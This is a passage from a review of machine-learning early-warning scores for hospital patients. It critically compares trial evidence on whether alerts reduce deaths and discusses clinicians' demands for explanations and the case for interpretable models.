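| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.11 |

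A hazard ratio compares how fast an event occurs in two groups. A ratio of 0.64 means that at any given moment, patients in units with the icon were dying at 64% of the rate in the other units. The confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in cardiac arrests could easily be chance. Patients in units with the icon also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. (The paper's summary calls this 11.2% shorter, but its own figures give about 9%.)

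According to NEJM Clinician, hospitals would need to use CONCERN for 250 patients to prevent one death. That figure comes from the raw percentages, and the adjusted ratio gives a number closer to 300.

More patients went to intensive care and fewer died, which fits the researchers' explanation that the icon led doctors to act earlier. Most nurses probably learned little about their own patients from the icon, but it may have helped by showing doctors that a nurse was worried.

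### How far to trust the CONCERN result

The 181 and 265 deaths exclude anyone who died after first having sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. This could have made CONCERN look better than it was, because a patient who went to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. But the adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 extra transfers, so it is unlikely that enough of those extra patients died to cancel the benefit, since nearly all of them would have had to.

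A more serious concern is that Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who had an order against resuscitation or for comfort care only, even if a doctor wrote the order during the stay, as long as it came before any of the counted events. A red icon could prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient. If that happened often, some of the sickest patients in units with the icon would have been left out of the count, and the recorded death rate in those units would have fallen even if no one lived longer.

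Randomisation also left some differences between the groups. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units and the icon group nine, and patients in usual care had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result for deaths. Patients moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

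Finally, the developers had trained the model on records from one of the trial's two health systems and validated it at the other. Nurses elsewhere may document differently or have less time for extra checks. The trial is still the best evidence that a machine-learning score can reduce deaths, but it needs to be repeated at hospitals that had no part in building the score.

### A learned score that made no difference

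*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display called CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia. CoMET uses data including continuous heart and breathing signals to estimate a patient's risk, which staff can follow over time. The researchers randomised 10,422 visits by bed location. Staff received training but were not required to respond to the score, although they also mentioned it on ward rounds, according to the trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*.

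CoMET did not reduce deaths or emergencies such as cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. But staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients towards them. The researchers removed these patients from the analysis when they moved. Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomisation, so a modest benefit remains possible.

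*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study of a different score, suggests that CoMET failed partly because it was inaccurate. CoMET's AUROC during development was only 0.63 to 0.73. The paper also suggests that the pandemic and the way the hospital introduced CoMET contributed. The lack of a required response can't be the whole reason, because CONCERN had none either.

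A third randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), had a better result with a more direct warning. Software read heart tracings from hospital patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome. The software analysed a heart tracing rather than the changing record of a ward stay, so this is only indirect evidence about early warning scores.

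### Two trials of alerts without machine learning

Trials of simpler alerts help show whether an alert needs machine learning to work. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used the three-item qSOFA score and at first ran silently on 45 wards. Every two months, staff on five more wards, chosen in random order, began to see the alerts.

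Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Every ward eventually gets the alert, but they start at different times, so researchers can compare wards that have it with wards that do not yet. They can then separate the effect of the alert from changes that affect all wards at once. This mattered because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and COVID-19 arrived partway through.

Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) describes the reduction as significant. Earlier randomised trials of sepsis screening were small and had mixed results, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*. The Saudi trial shows that an alert can reduce deaths without machine learning, but it compared the alerts with no screening, so it does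 not show that qSOFA works as well as a learned score.

The American kidney trial had a very different result. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury (AKI) at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For half of them, the doctor saw a pop-up that flagged the injury and offered a set of tests to order. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of the others had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, a difference well within what chance would produce.

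The two non-teaching hospitals had 765 of the patients. According to Physician's Weekly, 15.6% of those with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 60 deaths against 33. The finding is more credible because the researchers had planned in advance to analyse each hospital separately, but they also looked at several hospitals and outcomes, so chance may have produced part of the gap.

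The software sent an alert only when a patient's creatinine already met the KDIGO definition of AKI, so false alarms could not have caused this harm. The doctors' response may have caused it. NEJM Clinician reports that they ordered intravenous fluids more often after an alert, and too much fluid can be dangerous. Wilson suggested both this and distraction as possible causes, but told Medical Xpress that no single cause was clear.

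The alerts also came after the kidney injury had begun. A machine-learning score that predicts the injury earlier might do better, but only if doctors respond in a way that helps the patient.

### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

When researchers cannot randomise, they can sometimes compare patients just below and just above the alert threshold, which is called a regression discontinuity design. Suppose an alert fires at a score of 65. Patients who reach only 64 are almost as ill as those who reach 65, but they don't get an alert. If bad outcomes rise steadily with the score and then drop suddenly at 65, the alert is the most likely reason.

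*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford. After an alert, nurses and doctors followed a set routine to assess the patient together. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four general medical units. At the score threshold for an alert, the share of patients who needed the rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower than expected without the alert.

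The patient characteristics the researchers measured did not change suddenly at the threshold, which supports the comparison. But the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with much higher scores might gain more, or they might be so obviously ill that an alert adds nothing.

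The choice of outcome makes the result harder to interpret. The routine brought a doctor to the bedside, so nurses may have had less need to call the rapid response team. Fewer calls would then count as a benefit even if patients did no better. In the CONCERN trial, more patients went to intensive care while fewer died, and Stanford's measure would have counted those extra transfers against the warning score. Deaths are a better measure, but 963 patients are too few to detect a realistic change in the death rate.

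### Before and after

The simplest studies compare patients before and after a hospital switches on a score. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports one such study, published in *NEJM AI*, from 11 of its hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic index to call rapid response teams automatically when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

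The raw percentages work out to 24% lower odds of death, but the figure is 18% after adjusting for differences between the two groups of patients. Differences that nobody measured could explain more of the fall. The death rate could also have fallen without any change in care. If nurses recorded vital signs more often after the launch, more patients with a brief abnormal reading might have counted as high-risk, and these healthier patients would lower the group's death rate.

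Rapid response teams went to 37.5% of the high-risk patients after the change, up from 25.3%. These extra calls probably can't explain the whole benefit, because more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Deaths fell by about 3.3 percentage points after adjustment, while calls rose by 12.2 points. RWJBarnabas Health credits the whole programme, including staff training, greater awareness and earlier notifications.

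A similar before-and-after study tested COMPOSER, a machine-learning sepsis score, in two emergency departments in San Diego. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues linked the score's use to a fall of 1.9 percentage points in sepsis mortality. Patients also received the recommended sepsis treatments more often, which could explain the improvement. But the period before the launch included some of the worst of the pandemic, and other changes in care could also have reduced deaths.

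COMPOSER can also withhold a score. It first compares the patient's data with stored examples of people with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble either group closely enough, it reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction. This could protect a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. A similar check might have stopped the Korean kidney model that failed in Boston. But a patient with an unusual illness may get no warning.

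Kim and colleagues studied DeepCARS, a Korean score that predicts cardiac arrest within 24 hours from pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Three hospitals without rapid response teams introduced it at different times. Deaths fell from 1.26% of 70,933 admissions before its introduction to 1.05% of 93,828 afterwards, and the adjusted reduction was 15%. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21%.

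However, only 1,240 of the later admissions had an alert. A 15% reduction means about 170 fewer deaths, so if the alerts were responsible, they saved roughly one in seven of the patients who had an alert. That seems too many, especially as staff did not respond significantly faster after an alert than before the hospitals had the system. Staff could also see scores below the alert threshold, which may have helped some patients.

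The main rival explanation is that care gradually improved, which the researchers could not adjust for directly. When they matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with DeepCARS, but the fall in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant. At one of the hospitals, almost the whole period with DeepCARS overlapped with a national disruption to Korean healthcare in 2024, which may have changed which patients the hospital admitted.

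### Comparing patients by whether staff responded

Some studies use alerts for all high-risk patients and compare the patients whose alerts staff acted on with the rest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for DeepCARS at Inha University Hospital in Korea. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions with an alert. Cardiac arrests followed in 1.06% of these admissions and 2.07% of the others. Death rates were 1.70% and 2.74%, respectively.

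This compares patients who got a response with patients who didn't, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a hospital switches the score on. Those without a response were also older and had been slightly more ill on admission. Many had arrived outside the response team's working hours of 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and patients on nights and weekends may do worse for other reasons. But patients who got a response had slightly higher NEWS totals at the time of the alert, which would tend to make their outcomes worse.

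Timing can also bias the comparison. Suppose an alert fires at 2 a.m. If the patient's heart stops at 4 a.m., before anyone arrives, the patient counts as having had no response. If staff reach the patient at 5 a.m., the patient counts as having had one, but only because they survived the first three hours. This is called immortal time bias, and it makes any response look protective. Park and colleagues introduced this bias into their survival curves by measuring survival from the response for one group and from the alert for the other.

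They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain the result. To account for the whole difference in cardiac arrests, the factor would have to be about three times as common in one group and also triple the risk of arrest. But a factor about 1.5 times as common that raised the risk about 1.5 times would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. Long-term illness, which the researchers could not measure, might easily be that strong.

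The best-known study of TREWS, the machine-learning sepsis score whose alerts staff usually answered, has the same weakness. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the others. But clinicians may take longer to confirm an alert when the illness is unusual or the ward is overloaded, and either problem could itself raise the risk of death.

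Both studies are consistent with the idea that a fast response saves lives, but they cannot be used to estimate how many lives a hospital would save by buying the score.

### How can a mediocre score accompany fewer deaths?

At Yale, the Epic index ranked patients less accurately than NEWS, yet patients at Stanford and RWJBarnabas did better when hospitals used it. These findings are compatible because the treatment included the alert threshold, the choice of who would get the alert, and the instructions for what that person should do, as well as the score.

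An invented example shows how much the response to alerts can matter. The share of deaths that alerts prevent is roughly the product of the share of patients who would otherwise die whom the score flags in time, the share of those whose care changes because of the alert, and the share of those whom the change saves. Suppose one hospital has an excellent score that flags 80% of these patients, but alerts change care for only 20% of those flagged. If the change saves 10% of the patients who receive it, the alerts prevent 1.6% of deaths. Another hospital has a weaker score that flags 55%, but a team visits nearly all of those flagged and care changes for 80% of them. If the change again saves 10%, the alerts prevent 4.4% of deaths.

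The threshold also matters. RWJBarnabas used the index only to identify the highest-risk patients, so its AUROC over all patients was less important. About a fifth of these high-risk patients died, so visiting them was a sensible use of a critical-care team's time. Before the programme, three-quarters of such patients never had a team visit, which left plenty of room to improve their care.

In other studies of machine-learning scores, hospitals also changed how staff responded to alerts. Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor with remote nurses who reviewed each alert, and reported fewer deaths. Kim and colleagues point out that Kaiser also added staff to its response teams. Winslow and colleagues saw similar results after combining a machine-learning score with a redesigned workflow. It is unclear from either study how much of the benefit came from the score.

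A response team does not guarantee a benefit either. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cochrane review which concluded that traditional scores and response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. Park and colleagues describe a hospital that saw no improvement after automating NEWS, and they blame too many alerts. A better score could help in such a hospital by sending the team to fewer patients who don't need it.

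To measure how much the score itself contributes, researchers would have to change the score and keep the response the same. VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS at four Korean hospitals, comes close. DeepCARS replaces the traditional scores, while the response teams keep their existing rules and get about as many alerts as before. The trial finished recruiting in March 2026, and its researchers expect results in 2027.

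VITAL-MD's results may still be unclear. Its planners assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would prevent 40% of these arrests. In the earlier study at Inha, only 1.6% of flagged patients had one. If the trial hospitals are similar, the trial will have about a quarter of the expected arrests and could fail to detect a real benefit. Inha is also one of the four trial hospitals, although the protocol requires hospitals that have never used DeepCARS. Its staff may have kept habits they learned in 2023, which would make usual care there more like care with the score. VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, employs some of the researchers on this trial and on both earlier studies.

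## Why do clinicians ask for explanations?

Clinicians who ask why a score is high may want to choose a treatment, catch a mistake, check whether the alert adds new information, persuade a colleague, or defend a decision afterwards. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. When researchers ask in general terms, almost all clinicians call explanations important, but those who use a machine-learning score on their own patients are more divided. Many trust the score because it has been right before or because a colleague recommended it.

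### Five uses for an explanation

Clinicians cannot tell what to treat from a risk score alone. Suppose a score gives a patient a 78% risk of acute kidney injury, the example Lauritsen and colleagues use to introduce xAI-EWS. If the display shows that blood pressure has been falling since noon, the doctor can look for bleeding and give fluids. If it shows only the patient's age and a long hospital stay, the doctor can treat neither. Lauritsen and colleagues point out that with traditional scores, too, staff notice a high total but start targeted treatment only when they understand which measurements raised it.

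To help staff decide what to do, an explanation has to list things they can change or investigate. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. Ten of them wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. A senior nurse saw little value in being told the length of stay, because staff already know that long stays bring complications. But a useful input may not be the cause of the problem. For example, fast breathing may raise the score of a patient with pneumonia. A sedative would slow the breathing and lower the score, but it could make the patient worse.

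To catch errors, clinicians need to see the actual values and when staff recorded them. If a nurse types a pulse of 170 instead of 70, a colleague can find the mistake in seconds on a display that lists "pulse 170 at 14:05", but may not on one that lists only "pulse". Such mistakes are common enough to worry clinicians. An emergency physician quoted in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) said, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs."

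Sometimes the data behind a score are correct but don't indicate deterioration. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed users of CONCERN, the score based on nurses' behaviour, for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. One physician described a patient whose icon had turned yellow because staff had to document a great deal for unrelated reasons. To spot this, the physician had to know that CONCERN treats frequent documentation as a sign that nurses are worried.

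A doctor may also want to know whether an alert adds anything to what the team already suspects. A sepsis alert that arrives an hour after a doctor orders blood cultures may have been triggered only by that order, or by a high lactate result the doctor has not yet seen. The explanation therefore has to show what changed and when, and distinguish test results from staff orders.

This problem came up at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, where a machine-learning score called Sepsis Watch estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Rapid response nurses monitor the scores remotely and phone the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an emergency physician said that a phone call seemed to come an hour after every order for blood cultures. The physician concluded that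 cultures weighed heavily in the model, but nobody at the bedside could check this because Sepsis Watch provides no explanations for its scores.

To persuade a colleague, a clinician needs a reason the colleague will accept. A nurse at night might phone a doctor about a patient who looks unwell but has nearly normal vital signs. One nurse who used CONCERN thought a red icon could serve as evidence that such a patient needed treatment. At Duke, when Sepsis Watch rated a patient who did not look septic as high-risk, doctors asked the nurses why, and the nurses could not tell them. Some nurses therefore read the patient's chart before phoning and opened the call with what they had found, such as a cough or a lactate test. These findings gave the doctor a reason to listen, but the nurse had chosen them, and they may have had little to do with why the score was high.

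A persuasive score can also lead clinicians to settle a disagreement the wrong way. A junior doctor in the Australian study feared that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data over someone's gut feeling.

Finally, clinicians may have to answer for what they did. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert at midnight and the patient dies at dawn, a review will ask what the doctor knew at the time. The hospital then needs a stored copy of the score and its explanation as they appeared that night, because an updated model might give different reasons. When Sepsis Watch was new, some doctors asked the nurses whether it had to do with lawsuits. They feared malpractice claims if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. (What the law requires is a separate question, covered later.)

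The ten clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Because the purposes of explanations differ so much, a single type is unlikely to serve them all. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that clinicians in a study of a deterioration model preferred to see several types at once.

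### What clinicians said when asked

The table compares the main interview and survey studies, which differ in whether the clinicians had used the score on real patients and whether they could already see any reasons for its value.

| Study | Clinicians | Place and time | Score | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 6 from intensive care, 4 from emergency care | Children's hospital in Toronto, published 2019 | Two imagined tools | None, only discussed |
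| *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* | 13 doctors, 7 nurses | American community hospital, 2018–19 | TREWS, in use | List of inputs, with stars for the most important |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 7 emergency doctors, 8 rapid response nurses | Duke, 2019 | Sepsis Watch, in use | None |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 8 doctors, 1 physician assistant, 8 nurses | Two hospitals of Mass General Brigham, from late 2020 | CONCERN, in use | Five groups of inputs and their importance, after a click |
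| Rahman and colleagues | 7 doctors, 7 nurses | Intensive care in Australia, 2024 | Prototype | Three main factors |
| Darla and colleagues | 57 surveyed, 11 interviewed | Intensive and emergency care at Emory, Atlanta, 2025 | Mock alerts | Varied |

Support for explanations was strongest when clinicians judged tools they had not used. Researchers in Toronto asked intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant factors the model used. A junior doctor said that a number would carry less weight in a decision if its meaning was unclear. But the clinicians saw little use in an emergency for examples of similar past patients. Most of them already knew about machine learning in medicine or took part in research on it, so they may have been unusually interested in how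 models work.

The Emory survey found the same enthusiasm six years later. All 57 clinicians rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI tool's output increases their trust. But only 22 of them had used AI in their clinical work. Transparency was also easy to rate as important because the survey did not make them choose between a transparent tool and a more accurate one.

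"Transparency" can also mean showing the evidence for a recommended treatment, which is different from showing why the software picked a particular patient. When the 11 interviewees at Emory compared two versions of an alert about intravenous fluids, seven preferred the one with a fuller rationale and a link to the study supporting the treatment.

Users of TREWS, the learned sepsis score, were much less interested in its reasoning. None of the 20 fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. One physician said knowing it was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining" would be more than enough. They cared more about their own experience with TREWS, the recommendation of a colleague or department head, and studies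 of its accuracy. An emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the ones at this hospital.

However, the TREWS interviews do not show that clinicians don't need explanations. The screen listed the inputs and their values, although users had little time to explore it. Because TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a doctor could usually confirm at the bedside that something was wrong. When the interviewers asked users what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after staff had dismissed the alert. The researchers list a company, Bayesian Health, among their affiliations.

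Users of CONCERN differed in what they wanted to know about the score. One physician wanted to see the vital signs "or the whatever that is making the score change". Another needed no more detail because the score was just one extra piece of information. A third would be more inclined to use it after a peer-reviewed study, and a fourth said a colleague's story about catching a deteriorating patient early would "pull like a lot of weight". Schwartz and colleagues think the difference depends partly on how much clinicians rely on the score. The interviewees knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism.

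Many CONCERN users wanted to know which single value had turned a patient's score yellow or red. A traditional score can often show this, but a machine-learned score may combine many inputs, none of which is decisive. Some nurses also wanted to know how to document "correctly", and a few had changed what they wrote to make the score match their own impression of the patient. If this became common, CONCERN would no longer be measuring the behaviour it was trained on.

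At Duke, nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than doctors did. The nurses had received data on the programme's results, and three of the eight had helped design it. Some of the doctors wanted to know how the model reached its predictions. Several asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed but Sepsis Watch had detected. Such feedback would give them evidence of how the model performs in their own hospital, which an explanation of a single alert cannot do.

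Rahman and colleagues offer one way to reconcile these views, arguing that explanations matter most when a tool is new or the clinician is inexperienced, and less once the tool has proved reliable. This fits the contrast between Toronto and the TREWS hospital, but the Australian clinicians each gave only one interview, about a prototype, so the study did not observe whether their needs changed over time.

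Participants in the Australian study also saw two sets of reasons for the same prediction, each from a different explanation method. In one case, the first method's top-ranked reason was the vital sign that later triggered the ward's alarm, and the second method did not list that sign. Such disagreements did not bother the clinicians much as long as the prediction was right. Six of the 14 indicated that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed all the clinicians at a similar hospital. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the study did not test how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

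Clinicians seem even less interested in explanations when they can check the answer themselves. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, which concerns software that reads heart tracings, most interviewees did not need to understand the algorithm if its accuracy was high. "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," one said, explaining that staff were already overwhelmed. Doctors who doubt the software's reading can look at the tracing, but they have no such check for a prediction about tomorrow.

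### Is tested accuracy enough?

Lauritsen and colleagues call transparency and explainability "an absolute necessity" for the widespread use of AI in clinical practice. They argue that because a wrong prediction can have grave consequences, clinicians must understand how the model reaches its predictions, so they can recognise when a particular prediction may be wrong and trust the model otherwise. They built xAI-EWS to meet this need, but left it to later studies to compare how well its explanations work for clinicians.

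This is too strong as a claim about what hospitals will adopt. Duke put Sepsis Watch into routine use without any explanations, although its nurses partly made up for their absence by reading charts. Staff at the TREWS hospitals answered most alerts, and interviews at one of them suggest that the explanations were not the main reason. The claims about recognising errors and choosing treatments are more plausible, but they are about how well clinicians use a score, and hospitals can adopt a score that clinicians use badly.

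Others argue that medicine has never required this kind of understanding and should ask for tested accuracy instead. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Experienced doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements either. Convincing explanations have also done harm, as when surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. They did so for decades before clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that chooses a simpler but less accurate model for the sake of an explanation harms its patients.

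Under this argument, developers would still have to test a model on the exact task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives, measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it after launch, so hospitals would not have to trust whatever a vendor sells. Few of the scores described so far have met all of these requirements.

A well-known neural network for pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it might have discharged some of the patients in greatest danger. Supporters of explanations argue that any doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would have spotted the problem.

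Defenders of tested accuracy reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, and a test of that decision would have exposed it. That is true, although inspecting the model is far cheaper and safer than waiting for a trial to reveal the harm. But a developer can do this once, before launch, so the example does not show that every alert needs an explanation at the bedside.

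Critics of the accuracy view also argue that a less accurate model may be better for patients if clinicians can interpret it. This is possible, because a score helps only if staff respond to it well. But checking whether it is true of a particular score would require trials that measure patients' outcomes, which defenders of tested accuracy already want.

### When most alerts are false

The comparison with aspirin and lithium works less well for alerts that are usually wrong. In the Tufts study of the Epic Sepsis Model, only about one flagged stay in seven involved sepsis. A doctor there who fully trusted that figure would conclude that any given alert was probably false. The doctor needs to know whether a particular alert is right, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

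Tested accuracy may still be enough if the hospital decides on the response in advance and the response is quick and low-risk. If a nurse visits every flagged patient, the nurse doesn't need an explanation to decide whether to go, and researchers can test the score and the visit together. An explanation could still help the nurse know what to look for. A one-in-seven chance of sepsis is a much weaker reason to give a course of antibiotics than to send a nurse, so the doctor needs more information first.

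Explaining alerts may not be enough to create trust if many of them are false. Before TREWS, the community hospital used a sepsis alert built from a few simple rules. Clinicians could have understood its alerts, but they distrusted it because it was often wrong and kept flagging patients whose diagnosis was already clear. All 20 interviewees preferred TREWS, though they did not understand how it worked. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views, lists frequent false alerts, low precision and a lack of transparency among the reasons for distrust, of which an explanation addresses only the lack of transparency.

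An explanation also does not, by itself, show which alerts are false. Suppose two patients are both breathing 28 times a minute with a pulse of 115, and a score flags both. One has sepsis, and the other has just climbed the stairs. Both alerts have the same explanation because the score was calculated from the same numbers. A nurse who saw the second patient on the stairs can dismiss that alert, but only by using information that was not included in the score. Explanations can therefore help staff who have such information to sort alerts, but they are much less helpful to a remote nurse who sees only the same record.

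For a rough estimate from the Tufts figures, suppose that seeing the inputs let staff dismiss a fifth of the false alerts, because of typing errors or facts they already knew, without dismissing any true ones. PPV would rise only from 14.5% to about 18%. In the study of automatic rapid response alerts, recording errors caused two-thirds of the false alerts. If staff could dismiss that share, PPV would reach about 34%. A hospital can check which case is closer to its own by reviewing a sample of its false alerts and counting how many staff could have dismissed by glancing at the inputs.

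## How is a risk score explained?

Hospitals can use a score simple enough for staff to interpret directly, or they can use additional software to calculate how much each input contributed to a complex model's prediction. These contributions, called attributions, describe how the model reached its score. They do not show what is making the patient ill, and different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Researchers have also begun to predict which treatment a flagged patient needs and to use language models to write explanations in ordinary sentences.

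### Scores that need no separate explanation

Anyone with the NEWS2 chart can see where each point comes from. A logistic regression model is almost as easy to read. In a made-up model where the log-odds of the outcome are −7 + 0.15 × breaths per minute + 0.01 × pulse, each extra breath per minute multiplies the odds by e^0.15, or about 1.16, whatever the pulse is.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. The curve for breathing rate can show higher risk when breathing is either very slow or very fast, and staff can still read each input's contribution off its own curve. Explainable boosting machines are additive models that learn these curves with boosted trees. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a version even closer to NEWS2. It uses only trees with a single yes-or-no test and adds them up into a table of points, so "the explanation is the model itself".

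Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, describe software that chooses a risk score's inputs, cutoffs and points together. One of its scores predicts death among intensive-care patients from 15 inputs. Being over 80 adds 13 points. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk of death, and 67 points means a 50% risk. Developers can require the risk to rise steadily with an input such as bilirubin. The software also produces many scores of similar accuracy, so doctors can reject any that look medically wrong.

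*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that interpretable models should replace complex ones wherever the stakes are high. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell which 10% it is wrong for.

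An explanation can also include inputs that the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the approximation could have closely matched COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS didn't use race.

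Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a score with facts that aren't in the database. A nurse who saw the patient climb the stairs can discount the NEWS2 points for pulse and breathing, but has no good way to tell how far to adjust the risk from a black-box model.

### What simple models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as most hospital measurements. But logistic regression, which is easier to interpret than boosted trees, has usually predicted deterioration less well. The table gives AUROCs for patients held back from training.

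| Study | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churpek and colleagues, 21 American hospitals | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.766 |
| *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, external patients | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Lashen, St John and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, one hospital in Abu Dhabi | 0.778 | 0.654 | 0.682 |

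The Abu Dhabi comparison is the cleanest because all three methods used the same seven measurements. Lashen and colleagues found that temperature had more influence on the boosted trees than any other input, yet its weight in the regression was almost zero (0.001). The regression is transparent but a poor model, because fever and low temperature can both signal danger and a single weight cannot raise the risk score for both. Staff who read the regression would wrongly conclude that temperature hardly matters.

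NEWS beat the regression there, probably because its points do rise as a measurement moves away from normal in either direction. An additive model with curves might therefore close much of the gap, but Lashen and colleagues did not test one. In the American study, the two models also used different inputs, so the gap of 0.059 does not measure only the performance lost to transparency. The older logistic model, which slightly beat the boosted trees in one group of hospitals, fell below NEWS in another (0.754 against 0.808).

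Evidence from intensive care gives more support to Rudin's view. The points scores developed by Zhu, Tian and colleagues reportedly predicted death as well as complex models did, and about as well as APACHE IV, a standard intensive-care score, with at most a third as many parameters as APACHE IV. However, Rudin is one of the researchers, and predicting death in intensive care differs from predicting deterioration on a ward.

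*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a general methods paper, found that an additive model was slightly less accurate than a black box, with an AUROC of 0.900 compared with 0.917. Contrary to Rudin, it concludes that the more accurate model should be kept and explained. The researchers built new predictors from the explanations alone and found them nearly as accurate as the black box. This is reassuring about the explanations on average, but a doctor can't use it to judge whether the explanation for a particular patient is right.

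A fair test on wards would train an additive model on all 97 of eCART's inputs. Even if it matched the boosted trees, nobody could take in 97 curves at the bedside. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, so a transparent model also has to use few inputs.

### Passing relevance back through a network

xAI-EWS, the Danish neural network, has too many layers of weights for anyone to read directly. It explains its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. The software starts with the network's output for an illness, before conversion to a percentage, and treats that number as an amount of relevance to share out. Working backwards, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

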